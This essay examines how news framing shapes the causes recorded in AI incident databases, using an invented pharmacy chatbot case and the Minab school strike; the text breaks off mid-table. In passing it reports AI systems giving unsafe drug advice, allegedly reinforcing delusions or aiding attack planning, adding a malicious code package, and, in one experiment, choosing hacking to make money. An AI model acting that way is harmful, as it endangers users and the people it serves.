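# How News Framing Shapes Causal Attribution in AI Incident Records

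## What AI incident records contain and what their causal claims mean

An AI incident tracker is a public database that collects and classifies events in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Typical entries concern robotaxis that hit pedestrians, court filings with citations a chatbot made up, and scams that use a cloned voice. Researchers and policymakers use the trackers to see which harms are becoming more common and what causes them. The people who run the trackers seldom have access to the AI systems or their logs. They work mostly from news stories, with some court filings, company statements and official notices, so an entry's explanation of a harm usually starts with a journalist, a litigant or a company.

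A causal attribution is a claim about which actor, system or condition produced a harm. News stories and coded incident records usually contain one. How much the stories shape the records matters because the records are used in statistics, risk rankings and safety evaluations.

### The four main trackers

The AI Incident Database (AIID), run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, opened to the public in November 2020. Anyone can submit a document, and editors decide whether it describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm "to people, property, or the environment where an AI system is implicated". The editors distinguish a report, which is one source document, from an incident record, their own short account of one event. The record has a title, a date, a description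 of about 500 characters, and fields for the developer, the deployer (whoever used the system), the harmed parties and the systems involved. In March 2026 the database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, or about four reports per incident, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). By mid-November the newest record on the AIID's front page had the ID 1828, which is not a count of incidents because editors retire the IDs of duplicates.

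The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) belongs to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It is largely automatic, with software gathering clusters of news articles and language models sorting them. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which AI led directly or indirectly to harm, and a hazard as one that could plausibly lead to harm. In early December 2026, AIM listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards. Earlier that year, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, so more than a third of the entries at that time concerned harm that had not happened.

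The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk. The OECD's catalogue entry, *AIAAIC Repository*, describes it as independent of government and industry. Because the repository covers controversies, it includes disputes that other trackers might leave out, such as the complaint that Adobe trained an image generator on competitors' pictures. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) drew 1,478 entries from the repository.

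The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from the AIID. It uses a language-model pipeline to code each incident for cause, type of risk and severity, based on the AIID's reports. The tracker covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. Because an AIID record and its MIT codes are based on the same articles, they are not independent findings about an event.

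Adding these totals together or ranking the trackers by them would be misleading because each tracker defines an entry differently. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), an entry is an incident with its linked reports in the AIID, a cluster of news in AIM, and an incident or a controversy in AIAAIC. Entries can also overlap or combine separate events. On December 1, 2026, AIM had one entry on AI-assisted breaches of Canadian government networks and another that combined breaches in Canada with a British test in which OpenAI models broke into a simulated network. The Canadian breaches appear to count twice, and the second entry is a composite narrative, meaning that it records several cases, here real breaches and a test, as if they were one incident. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) screened the AIM entries for actual harm, merged duplicates across the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM, and arrived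 at 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, of which 6,129 came from AIM alone.

### From event to statistic

An invented case shows the steps, starting with the event. A pharmacy chain puts a chat assistant on its website. A man asks whether he can take a certain painkiller with his blood thinner. The assistant answers that he can, and he spends two nights in hospital with internal bleeding. The software firm that sold the chain the assistant tells buyers in its manual to pass questions about drug combinations to a pharmacist, but the chain had switched off that handover to shorten waiting times.

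A newspaper interviews the man's daughter and runs the headline "Rogue chatbot put my father in hospital". The reporter does not know about the handover. Two other outlets rewrite the story, and three weeks later a trade journal reveals what the chain had done. An editor at an incident tracker attaches all four reports to a single record and titles it "Pharmacy Chain's Chatbot Allegedly Gave Unsafe Drug Advice Before Customer's Hospitalization".

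A coder, human or machine, then picks a cause code, a category that records why the incident happened. Under the MIT scheme, the coder must say, among other things, whether an AI or a human caused the harm and whether anyone intended it. If the coder chooses "AI" and "unintentional", the man's case is included when somebody else counts the codes and publishes the share of incidents that AI systems caused.

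The cause recorded for an incident can depend on which reports the coder reads. A coder who works in the first week will miss the handover, and the record may never be updated. Some research designs also leave out later reports. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* uses only the first article linked to the incident for each of its 9,705 entries. This keeps heavily covered events from dominating the sample, but it also excludes corrections made in later articles.

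Published figures of this kind are common. In an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, 51% of incidents were coded as intentional harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also reports that this share has risen every year since 2021, as has the share attributed to humans rather than to AI. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, used AIID data to claim that reports of AI incidents grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Booth's figure depends on which events entered the database, while the MIT figures also depend on the cause codes. Among 1,600 incidents, one wrong code changes a share by about 0.06 percentage points, but a reporting habit that shifts 160 codes in the same direction changes it by ten points.

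### Cause, responsibility, liability and blame

Everyday language runs together several questions about a harm, and the pharmacy case has a different answer to each.

| Term | Meaning | In the pharmacy case |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Something that helped to produce the harm | The assistant's wrong answer, without which the man would probably not have taken the painkiller |
| Contributing factor | A condition that helped to produce the harm without being its only cause | The missing handover, the pressure on waiting times, the warning leaflet that the man did not read |
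| Responsibility | Who had the duty and the means to prevent the harm | The chain for its settings, and perhaps the software firm for selling an assistant that could answer such questions at all |
| Legal liability | Whom the law of a particular place requires to pay or to face a penalty | Open until a court rules, and possibly for ever if the parties settle |
| Blame | A moral judgment that someone acted wrongly | The daughter blames the chatbot, and the chain's pharmacists blame their managers |

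Under the usual test for causation, the but-for test, something is a cause if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it. AIID editors apply this test to the AI system when they decide whether to admit an incident. The wrong answer counts as a cause, and so does the chain's decision to switch off the handover, since a pharmacist would probably have caught the danger. Almost any harm has several causes, and the test does not rank them. Strictly, then, the wrong answer is also a contributing factor. A writer whose headline names *the* cause has picked one of several, often for good reasons such as novelty or the chance of preventing a repeat, but the but-for test is not the basis for that choice. A cause code that allows only one answer forces the coder to make the same choice.

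Atherton and McGregor state that an "implicated" system need not be the sole or dominant cause of an incident, and that the word does not mean that the developer broke the law or that anyone has proved a technical defect. A deepfake scam meets their criterion even when the software worked exactly as its maker intended. The role fields also need careful reading, because a "deployer" is not always a responsible company. The AIID lists the hackers who exploited an AI system at Meta as "deployers" alongside Meta itself. *Whose Risks Count?* relied on its own coder's reading of the sources instead of such labels.

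The titles also differ in the strength of their causal claims. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists new records for May to July in which ChatGPT allegedly "aided" the planning of a mass shooting in Florida, a teenager in Israel allegedly "consulted" it about ways to attack, and GPT-4o allegedly "reinforced" a Californian man's delusions before a suicide attempt. "Aided" makes a fairly strong causal claim. "Consulted" leaves open whether the answers made any difference, and "before" gives only the order of events. Coding the records by cause removes these distinctions unless the coding scheme includes a way to record them.

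Some records contain no settled cause. In November 2026 the AIID added an incident in which a self-driving bus struck a stone wall in Toyooka, Japan, on the first day of a passenger service. The city said in a notice that the bus had swerved to avoid a large oncoming vehicle, and that the cause of the accident was unknown and under investigation. The record is sound evidence that a collision took place, but assigning it a technical failure code from that notice would be guesswork.

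### Allegations and verification

The AIID's policy is to record publicly documented allegations without independently adjudicating every factual claim. Its editors try to show this in their wording. They add "allegedly" or "reportedly" to a claim from a pending lawsuit. If a court or regulator has formally found a violation, the title can state the finding directly. After a settlement without admission, they still describe the wrongdoing as alleged. Titles summarize what sources support, and Atherton and McGregor tell researchers not to read them as findings of legal liability or technical causation. The database therefore contains allegations, admissions and official findings, and a count of its records gives each the same weight.

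The OECD checks less. It describes AIM as a monitor of "media discourse" and does not independently verify the accuracy or completeness of the articles AIM collects, or endorse the articles and incidents it includes. For example, an entry from December 2026 covers parents in eight US states who sued Google, alleging that its Gemini tools harm pupils' education and well-being. The entry is classified as an incident, and the machine-written explanation of that label refers to "realized harm (or at least alleged harm)". The label is defensible for a monitor of media reports, but the entry does not establish that Gemini harmed the pupils, because the OECD did not check the allegation.

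### News frames

*Framing: Toward Clarification of a Fractured Paradigm*, a 1993 article by the communication scholar Robert Entman, proposed a widely used definition of framing. To frame is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient in a text, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, an interpretation of its cause, a moral evaluation or a recommended remedy. Entman's example was the Cold War frame in American news. Coverage that used it presented certain civil wars as problems, attributed them to communist rebels, condemned those rebels as aggressors and favoured US support for the other side. A text may perform only some of these four functions, and one sentence can perform several.

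In the newspaper's story about the pharmacy, the problem is chatbots that give medical advice, the cause is an unreliable machine, the software firm is reckless, and the suggested remedy is a ban. In the trade journal's story, which takes the handover into account, the problem might be understaffed pharmacies and the cause a management decision. The chain would be careless, and the remedy would be for a pharmacist to check every medical question. Every sentence in both stories could be true. The stories differ in what their writers selected, including the cause.

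This difference in framing could affect which cause a coder records in the tracker, but Entman's definition is not evidence that it does. A coder who has only the newspaper story would probably choose "AI", and one who has only the trade journal might choose "human". A coder who reads both stories, or follows a strict rule about what counts as a cause, might choose the same code whatever the headline.

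### Selection bias and attribution bias

News coverage can distort a tracker in two ways, which the pharmacy case separates:

- **Selection bias:** two chatbots give the same dangerous advice, but only the one in the capital makes the news and enters the database.
- **Attribution bias:** the case from the capital enters the database, and its record names the software as the cause while omitting the handover that the chain switched off.

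Selection bias in the trackers is well documented. The AIID added 148 records between May and July 2026, and at least fifteen of them concern Kosovo. Atherton explains that reports of manipulated media around an election there prompted a search of past local press coverage, and cautions against using the cluster to measure how often harm occurs in the country. Agarwal and Nene (2025) found in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* that, as of May 2024, four named people had submitted about half of all AIID incidents, and that the outlets supplying the most reports were American and British. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, prominent companies and spectacular events to be overrepresented, and harms inside private organisations to be underrepresented.

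Attribution bias is harder to detect because doing so requires a better account of the same event, such as an investigator's findings or the system's logs. Neither more records nor agreement among coders corrects it, since coders may all take the same wrong cause from the same article. In the pilot study for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), the expert reviewers were told to use only the evidence in the AIID's reports. Their judgments can therefore be used to test whether a language model reads those reports as an expert would, but not whether the reports identified the right cause.

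The two biases may also have the same cause. When reporters blame a chatbot, they put AI in the headline, where an editor or a search program will find it. When they blame understaffing, they may mention the chatbot late in the story or leave it out, and the tracker may never receive the case. If this happens often, the records will overrepresent incidents blamed mainly on AI, even when every coder follows the sources faithfully.

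## How news reports assign causes

A news story can point readers to a cause without stating one. Readers infer it from who acts in the headline, whom the reporter quotes and what the reporter leaves out. The pharmacy case could run under any of these headlines, all of them accurate:

| Headline | Who acts | Cause it suggests | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Chatbot tells patient painkiller is safe with blood thinner" | The chatbot | Faulty AI | The pharmacy chain and the software firm |
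| "Pharmacy chain disabled safety check before patient's bleed" | The chain | A management decision | The chatbot and the software firm |
| "Patient in hospital after mixing painkiller with blood thinner" | The patient | The patient's carelessness | The chatbot, the chain and the software firm |

Word choice in headlines also matters. "Rogue chatbot" presents the software as an agent that chose what to do, while "pharmacy's chatbot gave wrong answer" identifies the pharmacy as its owner.

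Background details can also imply a cause. In advice to reporters on covering road crashes, transport and urban planning researchers Goddard, Ralph and colleagues (2019) warn that mentioning that a dead pedestrian was outside a crosswalk invites readers to think that using one would have prevented the death. They suggest checking whether there was a crosswalk to use. In the pharmacy case, mentioning the unread warning leaflet would have a similar effect.

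The cause given in a news report depends largely on whose account the reporter has. A plaintiff's lawyer blames someone the plaintiff can sue, often a company, and describes that company's product or conduct as the cause. The company's spokesperson has reason to stress what the user did. Some officials work for the body that caused the harm, though they may seem more neutral. These may be the only accounts available in the first days, since investigators and courts can take months or years. Early stories are therefore more likely to repeat an interested party's explanation.

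### Experiments on framing and blame

Reporters can also present an event as a single case, which the political scientist Shanto Iyengar called episodic framing, or as part of a wider pattern, which Iyengar called thematic framing. In experiments for the 1991 book *Is Anyone Responsible?*, Iyengar showed people recordings of television news in which one story differed between groups, then asked who or what was responsible for the problem. Viewers more often held poor people responsible after an episodic story about a poor person, and more often named society or the government after a thematic story about poverty. The effect varied by subject, and the frame made little difference for unemployment.

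Incident trackers record each event separately, so many of the attached news reports are probably episodic. Iyengar's results suggest that such stories direct attention to the individuals involved and away from wider conditions. His results don't show whether readers of an AI story would blame the chatbot or the person using it.

Goddard, Ralph and colleagues ran a similar test with written news in *Does news coverage of traffic crashes affect perceived blame and preferred solutions?* (2019). They gave 999 people one of three versions of a story about a driver who hit and killed a pedestrian. The first focused on the pedestrian, the second focused on the driver, and the third added thematic material about other crashes to the driver-focused text. Some edits were as small as adding "by a car" to a sentence about the death. According to a summary of the research, *From Victim Blaming to Solutions*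 (2020), the driver-focused text reduced blame for the victim by 30%. Connecting the crash to others helped readers identify other causes and increased their support for sidewalks, crosswalks and lower speeds.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had participants read a fictional account in which a user's dealings with an AI system ended with hacked bank accounts. The researchers varied who chose the goal of making money and who chose hacking as the method. Between 52 and 56 people read each version and rated the AI and the user from 0 to 100.

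| Who made the choices | Causal rating of AI | Causal rating of user | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the method | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the method | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| AI chose the goal and the method | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

The AI did the hacking in every version. When it also chose the method, participants rated it as the main cause. Letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference. When the user chose both the goal and the method, participants gave the user a much higher causal rating than the AI, even though they thought the loss was about as likely without the user as without the AI, so they were not simply applying the but-for test.

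In another version, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the account. Participants rated the developer as a major cause and lowered their ratings of the user. A story that leaves out the developer may therefore make the user look more responsible.

These versions differed in what the AI did, so the experiment did not test wording alone. It is still relevant to headlines, because a reader who sees "rogue chatbot" may assume that the software chose its own actions, whether or not it did.

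*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested wording more directly. In the study, 718 people in the United States read several pages of explanatory articles about language models or recommendation systems. Some read that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by responsibility for harms in short scenarios, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. They also answered questions about loss of control, jobs, safety testing and AI's effect on society.

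The human-like language had little or no effect on any of these views. Another 97 people read articles warning of severe dangers from AI, and their views changed substantially, so the survey could detect a shift. Hou and colleagues leave open whether repeated exposure over months or years would have an effect that one sitting does not.

This result does not contradict the road crash experiment, because Goddard and colleagues changed the account of a particular death and asked who was to blame for it, while Hou and colleagues changed general articles and asked about unrelated scenarios. Together, the AI experiments suggest that readers respond more to what a story tells them about who made which choices than to human-like verbs. But neither experiment varied only the headline of a story about an AI incident. The participants in all of these studies were ordinary readers or viewers who were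 not asked to assign a cause code under written instructions.

### Political leaning and AI coverage

Outlets with different politics might blame different actors for the same harm. The closest large study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), measured which AI risks the outlets cover, not whom they blame.

The researchers searched GDELT, a database that indexes online news, for English-language articles about AI published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Nine of their 40 search terms came from articles in the AIID. After removing news aggregators and press-release sites, they had 178,172 links, from which they downloaded 31,252 articles. Many of the rest had disappeared or were behind paywalls.

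A language model, GPT-4o, then selected the articles that described effects of AI, summarized each negative effect in a sentence and sorted the summaries into seven risk categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository. On 300 summaries that the researchers had coded by hand, the model's labels earned an average F1 score of 0.90. (F1 combines how many correct labels a classifier misses with how many wrong ones it adds, and 1 is perfect.)

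The US part of the sample contained 7,893 articles from 69 outlets. The researchers classified the outlets' politics using ratings from Media Bias Fact Check, a website that places news organisations on a scale from left to right. The shares below are percentages of articles, and one article can cover several risks.

| Risk category | Left-biased outlets | Right-biased outlets | All US outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
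| Malicious actors and misuse | 36.2 | 43.1 | 31.1 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 24.9 | 36.1 | 20.2 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36.7 | 25.7 | 37.3 |
| Misinformation | 21.6 | 20.8 | 19.5 |

Outlets at both ends of the political scale covered misuse and discrimination more than the average US outlet. Coverage varied significantly with political leaning in all seven categories, most strongly for discrimination (χ²(4) = 116.52, p < 0.001). But the right-biased group is small, with 5.8% of the US articles (about 460), compared with 12.25% from left-biased outlets and 53.4% from outlets rated left of centre.

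These percentages do not measure which cause an outlet assigned. An article about a deepfake scam belongs under misuse whether its writer blames the scammer, the company that made the software or the platform that carried the video. The MIT repository has separate categories for causes, but the researchers did not apply them.

The quoted reports show that coverage in the same category can involve different culprits and victims. Under misuse, right-biased outlets reported government attempts to "make AI woke", while left-biased outlets reported that AI could "push far-right agenda on social media". Under discrimination, right-biased outlets covered Gemini's pictures of the American founders as people of colour, while left-biased outlets covered mortgage algorithms that rejected applicants of colour. Two outlets could therefore have identical category percentages and disagree completely about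 who causes harm.

Allaham and colleagues note that earlier research on partisanship in AI news is mixed. Brennen (2018) found that right-leaning British outlets emphasized economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones emphasized discrimination, bias and privacy. Roe and Perkins (2023) found no evidence of strong polarization in British headlines about ChatGPT and AI. In the Netherlands, Vergeer (2020) found that the business press was generally more favourable to AI than national papers were.

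These findings can all be correct, because headlines contain much less text than full articles, and British newspapers from one period may not resemble American websites from another. Even in the American data, left-biased and right-biased outlets gave misinformation nearly equal attention. The evidence supports the claim that politics affects which AI risks some American outlets cover, but not yet the claim that it changes the cause they give for a particular incident. Testing the second claim would require comparing how different outlets reported the same events.

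Journalists' interest in particular subjects also changes over time. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024) grouped the AIID's reports by topic in a student project, *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*. Accidents with robots were prominent between 2015 and 2018 and then faded, while reports on ChatGPT and other generative AI surged in 2023. Changes in a tracker's mix of causes could partly reflect such shifts in interest.

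### The Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US forces were choosing targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and recommends sites to attack. News reports since then contain several competing explanations for the strike, only some of which concern AI.

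At first the dispute was about who had hit the girls' school. A post on X on March 1 falsely stated that Iran had confessed to hitting it by mistake. The next day, when it was still unclear whether the United States, Israel or Iran was responsible, Ramirez Uribe (2026) corrected the post in *Iran has not claimed responsibility for deadly strike on girls' school*. President Trump initially blamed Iran and later expressed uncertainty, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

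On March 11 Reuters (2026), citing two sources, reported that outdated targeting data might have led the US military to hit the school. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cited two US officials who said that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the military then opened a formal investigation. A tracker that coded the event in its first week could have recorded the wrong country as responsible, as well as the wrong cause.

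The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other technical tools were to blame. It added that Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

Two weeks later, Baker (2026) objected in *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing* that the coverage focused on language models, which Baker thought had nothing to do with the targeting, and neglected years of human choices. According to the New York Times account, Claude played a small part in the process, so "nothing" may be too strong. Lawton and Mellor (2026) responded to the article in letters titled *Don't blame AI for the Iran school bombing*, arguing that the phrase "AI error" removes the human subject from the sentence.

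Later reports gave more detail about outdated intelligence. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, summarizes a Bloomberg investigation that relied on officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review. US databases listed the compound as a military site, although satellite images indicated that walls had separated the school from the neighbouring base by 2017. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but logged it in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database.

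Another explanation is that officers ignored warnings. Three sources told CNN that the military, for reasons of "expediency", had disregarded repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The alerts were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

The claim about over-reliance on AI also comes from Bloomberg's sources. According to their account in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), military records still labelled the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, Maven included it among the recommended targets, and some staff at US Central Command trusted the recommendations too much. Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did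 not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts. According to Erfan, Central Command's team of these specialists had shrunk from ten people to one.

Palantir denies that its software was at fault, telling Bloomberg that there was no evidence of this and that it was "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions for rechecking intelligence and flagging inconsistencies. Erfan treats this as fixing the gap that contributed to the strike. The change is weaker evidence than Erfan suggests, since a company may add a safeguard after an accident that its product did not cause. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that a person made the final decision, which EconoTimes presents as his own assessment.

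Most of these explanations are compatible. Old data could have put the school on a list, software could have passed it along, and hurried staff could have failed to check it. The accounts are harder to reconcile on whether software warned staff, which matters for the cause code. CNN's sources said that software warned people, who then ignored it, while Bloomberg's sources said that some staff had expected Maven to flag the old intelligence and it did not. Both could be true if the warnings came from a different system. Otherwise, the first account points to a human failure, and the second at least partly to a technical one.

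Maven's causal role also depends on what planners would have done without it, which none of the accounts settles. Planners working by hand from the same records might have chosen the same building, in which case Maven made little difference. But with hours to spend on the list, they might have looked at recent images and seen a playground.

Headlines about the Pentagon's findings on the US strike left out most of the causal detail. When the findings became known in September, the Iranian state outlet Press TV published *Pentagon probe finds 'cascade of preventable failures' behind US strike* (2026), a headline that does not mention AI. In a headline from the technology site Gizmodo, which Moskovitz (2026) shared on social media, over-reliance on Palantir's AI "contributed" to the strike. Erfan's headline was that the Pentagon "blames AI", but the text below it lists three failures, of which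 AI is one. The title of the French article *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* presents Palantir's AI as the origin of the strike, but its summary lists excessive use of the system as one of several contributing factors.

O'Connor's (2026) analysis for Newsweek shows the same mismatch. Its title is *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, but O'Connor concedes in the text that "Not all the blame can be put on the machine". A coder who read only these titles could reasonably choose AI failure as the cause for some and human failure for others. The full texts would give a fuller picture but not independent confirmation, because several of the September articles repeat the same Bloomberg investigation.

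The cause a report names also affects which remedy seems sensible. Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). This makes sense if the main problem was outdated data, but it is an odd remedy if the main problem was too much trust in software.

A UN fact-finding mission concluded that a US airstrike had hit the school with two cruise missiles, killing 157 people, including 123 children. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of attacking a civilian object. The findings, as EconoTimes reports them, cover who carried out the attack and its legal character, but do not assign a share of the cause to Maven.

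The Pentagon's investigation could do that, but its results remain unpublished. In early July, more than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) reported that there was still no final accounting. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) described pressure from Congress later that month. In October, Bloomberg's sources said that senior officials planned to hold the report back until after the November 3 midterm elections. The Pentagon had still not released it by November 26, when O'Connor wrote. The claim that over-reliance on AI helped cause the strike therefore still rests mainly on unnamed officials' descriptions of the unpublished report.

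## Deciding from news reports whether AI caused an event

News stories about an event such as the Minab strike reach an incident tracker long before anyone has settled what caused it, but the tracker must still decide whether AI played a large enough part for the event to count. Human editors make that decision under written rules at the AIID, while AIM uses language models, usually within days. Both can fail to catch a slanted story, meaning one whose selection or emphasis favours a particular cause.

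### The AIID's five questions

Atherton and McGregor have editors ask five questions before they create an incident record. A story that describes only a general danger can still enter the database as an "issue", the AIID's term for a harm that has not yet happened or become known.

| Question | What the editor needs | How a slanted story could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a specific event? | One occurrence or a traceable series, not a trend or a criticism | The writer hangs a trend story on one vivid case |
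| Is an AI system identifiable? | Evidence that AI was involved, even if the exact model is unknown | The writer calls ordinary software "AI" |
| Is the system causally implicated? | A part for the AI in producing the harm | The writer leaves out other things that would have led to the same harm |
| Is there harm or credible near harm? | An affected party and a consequence beyond ordinary inconvenience | An interested party's complaint supplies the evidence of harm |
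| Is the evidence adequate? | At least one source that supports the essential event | The slanted story is the only source |

People can use the fourth question for political ends. In one of the guide's examples, a false AI-generated video of a candidate counts as an incident because it circulated and prompted an official complaint. Such complaints often come from people with a stake in the election.

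The first question is harder to answer when harm develops slowly. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use, so an editor has to rely on journalists to establish when the event began and ended.

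Editors make the causal judgment in the third question, by applying the but-for test to the system's action, output, omission or delegated authority. To do this, they need to know what would have happened without the AI, which reporters seldom write about. Suppose the man in the pharmacy case had a doctor who had already told him to take the painkiller. He would have taken it whatever the chatbot answered, so the case would fail the test. But if the reporter never asked about the doctor, editors relying on the story would conclude that the case passed.

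A news report's framing often doesn't affect whether an editor admits an incident. The newspaper and the trade journal disagreed about whom to blame in the pharmacy case, but both reported the chatbot's wrong answer, so an editor could admit the incident based on either story. Framing is more likely to change the decision when the writer hides another possible cause of the harm or asserts a link to AI that nobody has shown.

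### From the source to the record

For each new record, the editor picks a baseline report, the source that establishes the event. Atherton and McGregor rank the candidates in this order:

1. A primary public document, such as a regulator's notice, a court filing, an official investigation or a company disclosure.
2. An independent report with clear sourcing and a stable public address.
3. A specialized or local source with facts unavailable elsewhere.
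4. A first-hand social media post, if it is the only direct evidence.

The top rank includes both official investigations, which may compare several explanations, and court filings such as lawsuits, which the plaintiff's lawyer writes to win. An editor who applied only the ranking could therefore start from the most one-sided document available. Atherton and McGregor warn that primary sources can be authoritative about what an institution did and still "self-protective about responsibility". They tell editors to consider whether a source is independent, and note that the strongest records often combine primary documents with journalism.

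Among sources of similar quality, editors prefer the earliest one without a paywall, although early stories rely most on interested parties. Editors can attach later reports, but they rewrite the description only if new information changes the essential event, the harm or the AI mechanism. In the pharmacy case, the trade journal discovered that the chain had decided to switch off the handover. Under a strict reading of the rule, this changes none of the three, because the chatbot still gave the wrong answer. The chain's decision could therefore appear only in an attached report and not in the description.

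The rules on hedging have a similar gap. Editors use "allegedly" and "reportedly" for both press claims and pending lawsuits, so readers can't tell from the word alone who made the claim. When a company admits an event but not wider wrongdoing, editors state the admitted part as fact and hedge the rest. This is accurate, but it gives the company some influence over what appears without a hedge. "Allegedly" also signals only that a claim may be false, so it doesn't alert readers when the source has left something out.

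Editors must also keep a source's rhetoric out of the record. They may not define an incident from a headline without independent review, and their titles must avoid clickbait and "rhetorical framing". An editor would therefore drop "rogue" from the pharmacy headline but could not restore the missing handover unless another source mentioned it.

The recommended title pattern begins with the system, its developer or its deployer, followed by the harmful thing it did or enabled. This is a sensible way to help people find records in a database of AI incidents, but it makes the AI side the actor in the sentence. The road crash experiment by Goddard and colleagues suggests that such wording can affect blame, although it did not test titles like these.

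If later reporting undermines a core premise, such as the claim that a video was a deepfake, editors should pause work on the record or revise it to show the uncertainty. If nothing still supports AI involvement, they may reclassify the record or remove it. Editors can do this only if someone notices the new reporting. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, by Mengesha and colleagues, counts 5,866 submissions to the AIID, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most sources reach the database because a contributor happened to read an article and sent it in, so a correction that gets little coverage could easily go unsubmitted. Researchers who downloaded the data before editors corrected a record would also still have the old version.

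The rule on reversals applies most clearly when AI turns out not to have been involved. It helps editors less when AI was involved but mattered less than the first stories suggested, as may be true of the Minab strike.

### How AIM sorts the news

AIM starts with Event Registry, a commercial news platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event into clusters. The OECD receives only clusters tagged with AI concepts such as machine learning, facial recognition or self-driving cars. A harm that reporters never connect to AI is therefore likely to be excluded before any model is used to assess its cause.

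About 1,000 clusters of articles remain each day. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each cluster and discards those that seem unrelated to incidents or hazards. A larger model, GPT-4o, then labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events. The same two models also label the individual articles from their content, and each cluster takes its articles' most common label. For example, if two of three articles describe a hazard, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard. The OECD says in one place that this process finds around 10 incidents and hazards a day, and in another that it finds 30 on average.

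The models apply the OECD's definition of an incident, not a but-for test, and no step checks an article's causal claim. For example, the machine-written reason on AIM's page for the OECD's *AI-Assisted Commit Enables North Korean Malware Attack on Crypto Trading Agent* (2026) first cites the article, which it says "explicitly states" that the AI model Claude Opus had added a malicious package to a program. The summary makes a stronger claim and refers to "direct harm caused by AI-assisted software development". But it also links the malware to a North Korean group and calls the model a co-author of the code change, so at least two human parties contributed to the theft.

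A slant in AI's favour can enter an incident record in the same way. The summary on the OECD's page *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026) states as fact that the cryptocurrency exchange's AI blocked $10.53 billion in risky funds and protected 5.4 million users, without attributing these claims to Binance.

Another model, o3-mini, writes each entry's title, summary and details, including the type and severity of harm. It works from three articles by different outlets, chosen by how highly the outlets rank in their own countries. Finally, software compares the new summary with the ten most similar ones already in AIM, and o3-mini decides whether any of them belong together. If two accounts of one event frame it very differently, their summaries might be too dissimilar to match.

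Until November 2024, AIM used much less of each article. According to the OECD's *Event Registry data*, one model searched for a sentence that described an AI incident, and a second categorised the incident from that sentence and the next two. The category could therefore depend on what the reporter wrote right after mentioning AI. In tests, the first model reached an F1 score of 90%, but the second reached only 57% on the type of harm. The OECD is relabelling the older entries with the current method, but its methodology gives no accuracy figures for that method.

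### When copies outvote reporting

News agencies sell the same story to many outlets, and the majority rule can count each copy as a separate vote. Suppose the doctors in the pharmacy case do not yet know why the man bled. Three newspapers report that the chatbot's answer could have endangered patients, and the model labels each article a hazard. A news agency publishes an interview with the daughter, who is sure the chatbot caused the bleeding, and the model labels that story an incident. Four other papers reprint the interview word for word.

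| Articles in the cluster | Hazard | Incident | Label for the event |
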